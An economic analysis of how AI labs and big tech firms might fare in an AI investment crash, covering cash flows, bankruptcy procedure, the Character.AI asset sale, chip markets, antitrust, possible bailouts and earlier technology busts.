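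Amazon's results show the same trend over a longer period. Amazon (2026) reports that in the 12 months to September its operating cash flow rose 29% to $168.3 billion, but its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion, mainly because of AI investment. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) cites Meta's financial report for the company's negative figure.

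Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row but totaled $19.7 billion over 12 months. Much of the third-quarter shortfall came from the timing of payments. Unsold hardware, customers' unpaid bills, taxes and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. Alphabet has started selling complete systems built on its own AI chips, so some of that cash may come back through sales.

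Together, the four companies brought in about $180 billion of operating cash in the quarter. That is roughly $725 billion a year, almost exactly what they plan to spend in 2026. If they could not borrow or sell shares, they could therefore repeat this year's spending by stopping dividends, but they could not increase it much. Analysts expect a large increase. Melissa Otto of S&P Global expects capital spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

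A crash would also reduce the companies' income. If their operating cash fell by 30%, they would have about $510 billion a year. Cutting spending to that level for a year would count as a collapse, but the companies would still be spending more than the $404 billion that Otto gives for 2025.

### What Alphabet could pay for alone

Alphabet's capital spending was $159.8 billion over the 12 months to September. Adding its $19.7 billion of free cash flow gives an operating cash flow of about $180 billion. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that capital spending is likely to reach $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. That operating cash flow would cover 90% of the 2026 figure but only 60% of the 2027 figure.

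If its operating cash fell by 30%, Alphabet would have $126 billion a year, over a third more than the roughly $91 billion it invested in 2025. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 3.3 gigawatts of data centres a year, well above OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. Search, YouTube and cloud customers would need some of the new capacity, but Google DeepMind could still train larger models each year.

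Research is a much smaller expense. Alphabet's shared AI research cost $7.7 billion in the third quarter, up from $4.5 billion a year earlier, according to Wallstreetcn's *豪赌AI烧穿现金牛* (2026). That is about 6% of Alphabet's revenue, and most of it is already deducted from the company's operating cash flow. Alphabet could keep its researchers through a long crash even if it stopped adding data centres.

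Alphabet's contracts limit how freely it could redirect its money. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031. That equals six years of operating cash flow. In a crash, Alphabet might have to keep paying for buildings and equipment it no longer wanted.

The failure of an independent lab would also hurt its cloud suppliers. Google Cloud had $561 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September, and Amazon's cloud business had $578 billion. If these totals include all the spending Anthropic has promised the two companies, Anthropic accounts for nearly a fifth of each.

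Amazon would have to cut back sooner than Alphabet. Amazon's operating cash flow over the past 12 months would cover only about three-quarters of its planned spending for 2026, and Jassy, its chief executive, expects to spend significantly more in 2027. But the plan also includes robots and satellites, which Amazon could postpone first.

Microsoft is in the strongest position. It lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion only because outside suppliers were late delivering data centre capacity. About 75% of its capital spending now goes on chips and other short-lived equipment, up from half a year earlier, according to 凤凰网. It can cut these purchases faster than it can abandon a half-finished building. But chips need replacing sooner than buildings, so a long pause would leave it with ageing hardware.

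### Whether they would want to

Shareholders have begun to object to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, their largest one-day fall ever. Amazon's fell about 7% in after-hours trading that day, when investors saw how much cash it was using (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Meta's rose more than 5% in the hours after its results, then dropped sharply the next day. In *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, Phillips (2026) takes this as a sign that investors are growing wary.

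None of the three companies lowered its plans in response. Jassy told investors that AI was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and that Amazon could afford it, according to Wallstreetcn's report of the call. But demand for the companies' cloud services was growing very fast at the time, and Google Cloud's revenue had doubled in a year. Managers would find it much harder to defend the same budgets if customers were leaving.

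Other shareholders cannot easily outvote the founders of some of these companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of Alphabet's votes in the same way. Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027 so that it can issue more shares without weakening Zuckerberg's control. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder.

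Zuckerberg's control of Meta did not stop him from cutting back in 2022 and 2023. In the third quarter of 2022, Meta's revenue was shrinking and its free cash flow was only $173 million. Its shares were soon down about three-quarters from their 2021 peak. Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 people that November and announced another 10,000 job cuts the following March. Meta had planned to invest as much as $39 billion in 2023 but spent $28 billion, according to its accounts, down from $32 billion in 2022. Amazon's capital spending also fell, from $64 billion to $53 billion, largely because it had built too many warehouses.

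A low share price can influence even a founder who cannot be outvoted, because companies like Meta pay staff partly in shares and then have to hand out more of them. But Meta's retreat was short and did not end its AI work. The company released its first two Llama language models in 2023 and invested $39 billion in 2024. A cut of the same proportion today, about 12%, would reduce Meta's spending from $140 billion to $123 billion.

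So far in 2026, Meta has protected its AI spending by cutting elsewhere. It is moving money from its virtual reality business to AI, and Meta (2026) reports that job cuts in May affected about 8,000 employees. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, about 75% of its operating cash flow for one quarter. Meta plans to appeal.

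Google has a stronger reason to continue, because AI threatens Search, the business that funds everything else. Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. People are asking Google more questions than before, but its AI Mode, which answers them in conversation, earns less from advertising than ordinary search does. If Google stopped improving its models, users could move to ChatGPT or another assistant. If OpenAI failed, Google would worry less about losing users, which would remove some of the pressure to spend.

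Amazon and Microsoft can profit from AI without having the best model. Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai, among others. Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models to exist within two or three years, with most companies using several. If two or three of those developers failed, Amazon could sell the others' models and might not train a replacement. The case for continued frontier training therefore depends more on Google and Meta than on the combined wealth of all four companies.

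### xAI inside SpaceX

Elon Musk controls SpaceX and wants to compete at the frontier, so xAI's problem is money. In the third quarter, capital spending in SpaceX's AI segment was nearly six times the whole company's operating profit. Operating profit understates SpaceX's incoming cash because it subtracts depreciation on satellites, rockets and chips, but adding that back is unlikely to close such a large gap. Without outside finance, SpaceX would have to build far more slowly.

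A merger with Tesla, which the two companies are considering, would do little to change this. Tesla's free cash flow in the quarter was about $1.5 billion, less than a tenth of what SpaceX's AI segment invested. Tesla has also cut its planned 2026 capital spending from more than $25 billion to more than $20 billion.

At its full rate, Anthropic's rent for SpaceX data centres would equal about half of the third-quarter revenue of SpaceX's AI segment. If Anthropic stopped paying, SpaceX would lose that money but get back a whole data centre in Memphis. xAI might then have more chips for training than it has now, as long as SpaceX could pay for the electricity and the interest on its debts.

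Yicai reports that S&P Global Ratings expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029. SpaceX is less able to wait that long than the other companies with frontier labs.

### Who pays for Chinese AI

Alibaba and ByteDance resemble the American hyperscalers on a smaller scale. Alibaba funds its Qwen models with money from e-commerce and cloud computing. In February 2025 it promised at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and it later said it would exceed that amount. Amazon spent more than $53 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. ByteDance, which is still a private company, earns most of its money from advertising on its apps, including Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app.

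DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by computer. Liang Wenfeng founded both, and the fund's profits paid for DeepSeek's early models, so the company could develop them without having to please outside investors. Moonshot has relied on venture capital. Its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's richest technology companies, which therefore have a reason to keep it in business.

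MiniMax and Z.ai are more exposed. When they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, MiniMax raised about $620 million and Z.ai about $560 million. At their 2025 rate of losses, those sums would last MiniMax about 21 months and Z.ai about 12, not counting the cash they already had or anything they have raised since. Like OpenAI, they need investors to keep buying their shares.

But their needs are small enough for the Chinese state to meet. At their 2025 rates, the two companies together spent about $1 billion a year. In January 2025 state-backed investors set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), enough in principle to cover that spending for nearly eight years. A much larger state fund, of 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), invests in the chip industry. Local governments also give AI companies cheaper electricity and vouchers for computing power. The AI fund has many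 other companies to support, and both start-ups have probably increased their spending since 2025. Even so, a rescue would cost China a tiny fraction of what it would cost the United States to cover the spending of OpenAI or Anthropic.

An American crash would affect Chinese developers mainly through share prices and chips. The sell-off on 5 November spread to South Korea. Foreign investors who had lost money on Nvidia might also sell shares in MiniMax and Z.ai, and new share sales in Hong Kong would then raise less. Alibaba and ByteDance would still have their Chinese shoppers and advertisers. Access to chips could improve or worsen, depending on whether American suppliers had unsold stock and whether the US government let them export it.

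Chinese developers could also gain customers. A company worried about OpenAI's survival might switch to a Chinese open-weight model. These customers would not necessarily fund the developer's next model, because other cloud companies can host the current one and keep most of the revenue.

### How closely the followers trail

In early December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, by Sebastian Raschka's calculation from benchmark scores published by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI found a longer gap of six to seven months in October, but it looked only at cybersecurity, and Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

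Both estimates compare publicly available models. American labs have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap to the real frontier is larger. Benchmarks may also make trailing developers look closer to the frontier than they are, because it is easier to train for well-known tests than for the full range of work that customers need.

If the American labs stopped, Chinese developers, who are a few months behind, could soon match today's best models. Going further would be harder without leaders to follow. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers save money by skipping research that the leaders have already done. Followers can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fake accounts to distill Claude on a large scale.

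If the leaders' pace halved and a follower three months behind kept to its old pace, the gap would close by half a month every month, and the follower would catch up after six months. In cybersecurity, where the gap is wider, catching up would take a little over a year. After that, the follower would have nobody ahead to learn from and would have to pay for its own failed experiments.

It is uncertain how fast Chinese development could then go. DeepSeek has published methods for training and running models more cheaply that developers elsewhere have adopted, so Chinese labs can do original research. But they have far less compute. Anthropic's yearly bill for research and other internal compute is nearly 30 times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on everything in 2025. Alibaba and ByteDance could afford more, but they would also have to get the chips.

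American companies that trail the leaders would face the same difficulty. Meta released its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, only in October 2026, and some of its recent progress may come from methods that other labs had already shown to work. Google is better prepared to lead because it has its own chips and has done frontier research for years. If only OpenAI failed, the followers would barely slow down, because Google and Anthropic would still be ahead of them. They would slow down much more if Google and the independent labs cut their research at the same time.

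## What happens to a lab that runs out of money

A frontier lab that ran out of money would probably not shut down immediately. Its investors and suppliers would first try to keep it running, since its failure would cost them a lot. If they gave up, a richer company might hire its researchers or buy the whole business, and a bankruptcy court would deal with whatever remained. No lab as large as OpenAI or Anthropic has gone through this, but several smaller developers have gone through parts of it. Their best researchers usually left long before any bankruptcy case began.

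### New money and easier terms

A struggling lab would probably start with a "down round", which means selling new shares at a lower valuation than before. If a lab's valuation fell from $1 trillion to $200 billion and it then raised $50 billion, the new investors would get a fifth of the company. At the old valuation, the same money would have bought about 5%. Staff own shares too, so a down round also makes them poorer and gives them a reason to leave.

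Suppliers may put money into a lab to protect their own sales. Nvidia already does this for neoclouds such as CoreWeave. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* calls Nvidia "something of a central bank" for these companies.

The lab would also ask its cloud companies to charge it less. Suppose it owes one of them $10 billion a year, and the cloud company could rent the same chips to someone else for $6 billion. The cloud company would do better to accept $7 billion than to let the lab default. If other customers would pay $11 billion, the cloud company would have no reason to lower its price. A lab can therefore expect the biggest concessions in a general crash, when chips are cheap to rent.

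But some cloud companies could not afford to be generous, because a company that relies on its contracts to reassure lenders can't easily let a large customer out of one. In mid-October 2026, CoreWeave's shares fell 25% in a week and the yearly cost of insuring its debt rose above 10% of the amount insured, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026). Managers replied that customers had signed contracts worth $104 billion, enough to cover the company's debts, but BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reports that the slide continued.

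Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, went through both steps in June 2024. According to press reports, new investors put in about $80 million, while suppliers forgave about $100 million of debt and released the company from about $300 million of future payments. Stability AI survived, but several of the researchers who created Stable Diffusion had already left. They founded Black Forest Labs, which released a leading image model that August.

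### Hiring the team and leaving the company

In 2024 three American start-ups that had been training their own large models each made a deal with a much larger company. The larger company hired the founders and many of the researchers, and paid the start-up for a licence to its technology. The start-up's investors got much of the money.

| Start-up | Hiring company | Reported payment | Who moved |
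|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | about $650m | Two founders and most of about 70 staff |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | about $330m | The chief executive and about two-thirds of the staff |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7bn | Two founders and about 30 of 130 staff |

The figure for Google's payment comes from AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026).

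None of the three start-ups was bankrupt, but each faced the cost of competing with far richer labs. All three stopped trying to build frontier models and continued as smaller businesses.

The researchers' work continued elsewhere, though not always at once. Noam Shazeer of Character.AI, who had helped invent the transformer, was soon helping to lead work on Google's Gemini models. Amazon released an AI agent from the former Adept team after nine months. Microsoft's new group took 17 months to release its first large language model trained from scratch, partly because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited which models the company could train on its own.

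A deal like this suits the buyer because the start-up keeps its debts, lawsuits and unwanted staff. A buyer could try the same with OpenAI or Anthropic by hiring a few hundred researchers without taking on their employer's compute commitments. The cloud companies would fight it, and a US bankruptcy court can reverse a deal in which an insolvent company gave up valuable property for too little. But a court cannot order researchers back to their old jobs, so the cloud companies could at most recover money.

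### How Chapter 11 works

Chapter 11 is the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises how it deals with its debts. Once the company files, its creditors must stop trying to collect and most lawsuits against it pause. The managers usually stay in charge. They can borrow on terms that put the new lender ahead of most older ones, and with the court's permission they can cancel contracts the company no longer wants.

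The company can then reorganise, which usually means creditors vote on a plan to give up some of their claims in return for shares. Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner with large data centres, did this after filing in December 2022. It kept running, came out of bankruptcy 13 months later with less debt, and soon leased much of its capacity to CoreWeave for AI.

The other route is to sell the business under Section 363 of the bankruptcy code. Character.AI took this route in autumn 2026, and its case is the closest so far to a frontier lab's insolvency. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, calls it one of the first dominoes to fall in the AI bubble.

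Character.AI had never come close to covering its costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures from the chief executive's statement to the court. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on compute, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. It cut costs by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own, but by August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Many employees had quit because they doubted it would survive. It also faced lawsuits over harm to young users, though Koebler notes that the company considered its business unsustainable even without them.

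The sale went like this:

- Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October and signed an agreement with Disney the next day. Disney's $20 million offer was a "stalking horse" bid, an opening offer that other bidders had to beat.
- On 4 November the court approved the rules for the auction. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which the company published, gave bidders until 24 November. It offered the assets "free and clear" of claims, so the buyer would not inherit the company's debts.
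- After an auction in early December, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney got a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology for its $20 million.
- The court was due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December. The company named a backup bidder and expected to complete the sales around 31 December, according to its statement *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

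Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports that a venture fund, Octave Fund I, set up the winning bidder in November. The winner, which is not a large technology company, plans to keep the app running. The bankruptcy itself did not stop any frontier research, because Character.AI's best-known researchers had left for Google two years earlier and the company had since stopped making its own foundation models.

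The process took 80 days from filing to planned completion. If OpenAI kept losing money at its third-quarter rate, it would need nearly $10 billion to last that long. It could reduce that amount by stopping research and cancelling contracts, but then it might have little left to sell. A large lab would therefore need to agree on a buyer or a lender before it filed.

### The queue of creditors

Lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as chips, get paid first, up to the value of those assets. The remaining money covers the costs of the bankruptcy, then some unpaid wages and taxes. Ordinary creditors share what is left, and shareholders get something only if every creditor has been paid in full.

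Suppose a lab sells its business for $20 billion. Secured lenders take $3 billion, and the bankruptcy costs $2 billion. If the lab owes ordinary creditors $150 billion, they share the remaining $15 billion, or ten cents for each dollar owed, and the shareholders get nothing.

Cloud companies would probably be the largest ordinary creditors of OpenAI or Anthropic. If the lab cancelled its contracts, they could claim their losses, minus what they could earn by renting the chips to others. Builder.ai, a British app-building start-up that became insolvent in May 2025, reportedly owed Amazon $85 million and Microsoft $30 million for cloud services.

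Claims this large would also give the cloud companies most of the votes on any reorganisation plan. They could accept shares instead of repayment, so Google, Amazon or Microsoft might end up owning much of a bankrupt lab without having planned to buy it. The new owners would then decide whether the lab kept training frontier models.

Character.AI's creditors probably won't get all their money back. The company put its debts at $50 million to $100 million, and the two successful bids total just over $52 million, some of it not in cash. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs for the filing. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

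### What a buyer would want

In 2024, Google paid about 50 times as much for a licence and the founders as both winning bidders offered in 2026. Lawsuits and losses in between explain some of the difference, and so does the departure of staff. Researchers are probably a lab's most valuable asset, and a court cannot sell them. A buyer has to persuade them to stay, usually with new shares or cash, and competitors can make them offers as soon as the lab's trouble becomes public.

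Model weights, the files that make up a trained model, lose value quickly. The best open-weight model trails the best released closed models by only about three months, roughly as long as Character.AI's sale took. After a sale that long, a buyer might get a released model little better than a free one. Any stronger models the lab had not yet released would be worth more.

If OpenAI went bankrupt, Microsoft might not need to buy its models. An October 2025 agreement lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. US bankruptcy law generally lets the holder of such a licence keep using the technology even if the bankrupt company cancels the agreement. Microsoft could then continue to serve customers, and other bidders would pay less for the same models. Microsoft would still have to hire the researchers to develop anything new.

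Customers can be worth little in a bankruptcy sale. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the sale includes 21 million user accounts, so the winner is paying little more than a dollar in cash for each. State regulators have objected to the sale, and the company has agreed not to transfer the accounts of users under 18. Businesses that pay a frontier lab millions of dollars a year would be worth far more, but most of those at Anthropic pay by use and could leave during a sale.

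The buyer can take over the compute contracts it wants, if it shows that it can pay, and leave the rest. During a shortage, it would want contracts signed when chips were cheap. In a crash, it would leave the expensive contracts and rent the same chips for less.

### Where the chips would go

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so if either ran out of money, its cloud providers would rent those chips to other customers. Where a lab has borrowed against its own chips, the lenders may have to rent them out themselves. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan to xAI in 2025. If xAI defaults, the lenders can take over Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 chips near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they have their money back.

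xAI used a different arrangement for its next cluster. A separate company would raise about $7.5 billion from shareholders and $12.5 billion in debt, buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI for five years. The chips secure the debt, so the lenders have no claim on the rest of xAI's business.

The value of a seized cluster depends heavily on the people who run it. McNulty puts the failure rate of modern AI chips at about 9% a year, or about 50 failures a day in a cluster of 200,000. Faulty chips can also spoil a training run without visible signs. The operations team knows which machines overheat and which cooling loops are unreliable, and a lender who lost that team might struggle to keep the cluster useful. A hyperscaler with experienced staff could probably get more out of the same chips, so it could afford to pay more for them.

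A neocloud's failure would raise the same problem. An expert told Kulp (2026) in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* that the data centres would get new owners or be "repriced" rather than disappear. But Feeley (2026) argues in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* that the chips lose value faster than their owners repay the loans, and that most of what creditors could recover is in sites that already have power and grid connections. He expects companies with strong finances to buy these sites cheaply. An unfinished site is worth less if its main customer leaves. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* that Microsoft cancelled a UK data centre project with Nscale in October.

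Rental prices in late 2026 do not suggest a glut of chips, although they had fallen earlier. Feeley cites an index in which the cost of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, fell about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. In mid-October 2026, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the typical advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts two newer chips, the B200 and the B300, at $9.52 and $10.85 an hour in the last week of November. Rents for the H100 and the B200 rose that week, even though share prices fell that month.

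In a glut, rents could fall very far before owners switched chips off. An H100 with its share of cooling and networking uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so a one-gigawatt data centre could run about 700,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that such a data centre costs $0.9 billion a year to operate, which works out to about 15 cents an hour per chip. Even if the true cost were twice that, an owner who could find a tenant would lose less by accepting 50 cents an hour than by leaving the chip idle.

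Cheap chips would help any developer that still had cash. At $2.74 an hour, $1 billion pays for about 42,000 H100s for a year. If the price fell by another 57%, it would pay for about 97,000. A surviving lab could use the extra chips to run more experiments, and researchers from a failed lab could start a new one at much lower cost. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia predicted in 2024 that falling chip prices would hurt investors but help start-ups.

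New entrants would still have to find investors during a crash, so established companies would probably get most of the bargains. The spare chips would also be scattered across many sites, so they would suit experiments and serving customers better than one huge training run, which needs many chips with fast connections between them. Lenders have already become choosier. Feeley quotes Elon Musk's claim that they have almost stopped funding AI data centre companies without other substantial revenue, while SpaceX borrowed $40 billion to buy chips.

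### Which buyers the law would allow

The most likely buyers of a failing lab are its competitors and suppliers, and US antitrust law forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition. The 2023 merger guidelines measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. The authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the total by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800.

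If four labs have 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of a market, the squares of their shares add up to 2,600. If one of the larger labs buys one of the smaller ones, the total rises by 1,200 to 3,800, far beyond the limit. Google would probably face this problem if it tried to buy OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon would find it easier to get approval, because its own models have attracted far fewer customers.

A buyer can argue that the lab would otherwise disappear, but this "failing firm" defence has three conditions. The lab must be unable to pay its debts in the near future, have no realistic chance of reorganising under Chapter 11, and have tried in good faith to find a buyer that would harm competition less. The last condition would be hard for Google to meet if Amazon or a group of investors had made a reasonable offer, even one below Google's.

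Hiring a lab's team instead of buying the company does not reliably avoid merger rules. In September 2024 the British competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger. It allowed the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much, which is not true of OpenAI. Even if the authorities approved a sale, a long investigation could damage the lab because researchers could leave while they waited.

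The US government can also block foreign buyers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases that might threaten national security, including bankruptcy sales, and the president can block them. When the Chinese company Wanxiang bought the bankrupt American battery maker A123 Systems in 2013, the government approved the deal, but A123's military business went to an American buyer. A Chinese bid for a frontier lab would have little chance of approval today, though the government would find it much harder to stop individual researchers from moving abroad.

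### Whether the US government would step in

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested the government might provide a "backstop" to help finance AI chips. After an outcry, she said OpenAI was not seeking one for its own commitments. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier labs, so if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company should be allowed to fail if it got things badly wrong.

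Sacks's argument works well if one lab fails, but if a crash hit every lab at once, the survivors might be unable to take over. OpenAI had also asked the government for less direct help. In October 2025 it proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers.

By the following summer, OpenAI was in early talks on public ownership and had proposed giving the government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). James (2026), in *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, writes that the stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation then, and that Altman reportedly wanted every leading American lab to contribute to a public fund. A gift of existing shares would bring OpenAI no cash, but it would give the government a financial reason to keep the company alive.

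The government has bought into a struggling technology company before. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money Congress had already set aside for chip production. That amount would cover only about ten weeks of OpenAI's losses at the third-quarter rate, so a rescue would probably need new money from Congress.

Some people already oppose a rescue. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for help if the AI market collapses. The usual case against bailouts is that investors take bigger risks when they expect taxpayers to cover the losses. In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, Kyrylenko (2026) argues from the right that government stakes in AI companies would concentrate more power in Washington.

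The government could also save a lab without saving its shareholders. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the US Treasury lent it about $30 billion, and within 40 days a court-supervised sale transferred the good parts of the business to a new company. The Treasury got about 61% of that company, and the old shareholders lost their investment. The government might put a frontier lab through the same process to keep its technology out of foreign hands or to protect services that government agencies use. It could do either without paying to develop the next frontier model.

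## What earlier technology busts did to firms and to progress

Booms in railways, telecoms, memory chips and AI have ended in busts that ruined investors and many of the companies they had backed. The technology usually kept improving, but investment sometimes took decades to recover.

| Bust | How far investment fell | Leading firms or labs that remained | Did the technology keep improving? | Time to recover |
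|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, 1970s | Britain stopped funding most university work; the top US labs lost little | All three top US labs | Yes | About 10 years in Britain |
| AI companies, from 1987 | The largest company's product sales fell 45% in two years | None of the four main makers of AI computers | Yes, by other methods | About 25 years |
| British railways, from 1847 | Construction spending fell by about three-quarters | Mainly the large companies | Yes | About 15 years |
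| US telecoms, from 2000 | Carriers' capital spending roughly halved | One of the three largest long-distance carriers | Yes | More than 20 years |
| Memory chips, 1985 to 2013 | The chip industry's capital spending fell about 40% in 2009 | Three of about 20 | Yes | A year or two after each bust |

The recovery times are only roughly comparable because recovery is measured by attendance at research conferences for AI companies, by the next building boom for railways, and by capital spending for telecoms and memory chips.

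### The disputed winter of the 1970s

An "AI winter" is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Many histories date the first one from 1974 to 1980 and blame James Lighthill, a mathematician who reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. He concluded that no part of the field had made the major impact researchers had promised, and the government stopped supporting AI at most British universities. In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a 1999 thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, Eve Phillips writes that British AI took ten years to recover. Large-scale funding returned in 1983, when the government started a £350 million computing programme because it feared Japanese competition.

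American researchers fared much better. Most of their money came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. In 1969 Congress told the department to fund only research with a direct military use, and DARPA began asking for practical results. But the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that DARPA's payments to the top three laboratories, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, did not "diminish much". DARPA did move money out of robotics. It also refused to extend a five-year speech recognition programme that had cost $3 million a year, though IBM and other companies continued that research.

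In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh reports that membership of the main professional group for AI researchers nearly tripled in five years, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. This growth makes it unlikely that the field was collapsing, but joining a group costs little, so it is better evidence of interest than of funding. Haigh accepts that the famous laboratories may have suffered.

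Haigh also points out that the research council asked Lighthill for his report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Britain had one main funder and one leading AI centre, so a single decision could do great damage. The United States had several strong centres, and its funder changed priorities without leaving the field.

### The end of the Lisp machine

The AI boom of the 1980s centred on expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules taken from human specialists. The computer maker DEC said that two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year. Many developers used Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the favourite programming language of AI researchers. The market for Lisp machines was worth $200 million in 1986. Symbolics had 58% of it, Lisp Machines Inc. 13%, Texas Instruments 12% and Xerox 9%.

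All four Lisp machine makers had left the business or gone bankrupt within seven years. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, Xerox closed its AI computer business in 1989, Texas Instruments stopped selling its machines in 1991, and Symbolics went bankrupt in January 1993. Texas Instruments and Xerox had other income and survived without their Lisp machines. A rich parent company can keep an AI business going through a bust, but it can also decide to close it.

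*Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reports that the company's product revenue fell from $101.6 million in 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988. Its machines were better than ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun but cost about twice as much, and by 1987 nearly everyone who wanted one had one. In 1986 Symbolics had also signed ten-year office leases because it expected to keep growing, a smaller version of today's compute commitments. It could not find enough tenants for the empty space, and Phillips counts the leases among the causes of its bankruptcy.

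AI software companies did better. Of the 13 AI companies that Phillips profiled, including two makers of Lisp machines, three had gone bankrupt by 1999, three had become part of larger companies and seven were still independent. Most of the survivors had moved to narrower products, such as software for customer service. A frontier lab could also survive by moving to narrower products and no longer matter to AI progress.

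Cuts in public funding did not cause the first failures. Federal funding for AI research, including DARPA's large Strategic Computing programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $257 million in 1987 and $274 million in 1988. Lisp Machines Inc. was already bankrupt by then. Graylin and colleagues link part of Symbolics' decline to the end of the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, which had supported many expert systems projects. But that programme formally ran until 1993, so cheaper rivals and a saturated market seem to have mattered more at first.

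The AI researcher James Hendler blames the bust on government funding cuts in the 1970s. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) summarises his argument that the cuts took five to ten years to do their damage because projects with approved funding continued. But federal funding more than doubled just before the bust, so the earlier cuts can explain only a small part of it.

DARPA prolonged the AI winter by pulling back its support. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) describes how the agency abandoned its self-driving military vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned to other kinds of computing. The DARPA budget that included basic AI research fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. Companies had also discovered that expert systems needed a lot of maintenance. DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems in 1989, which few other companies could afford.

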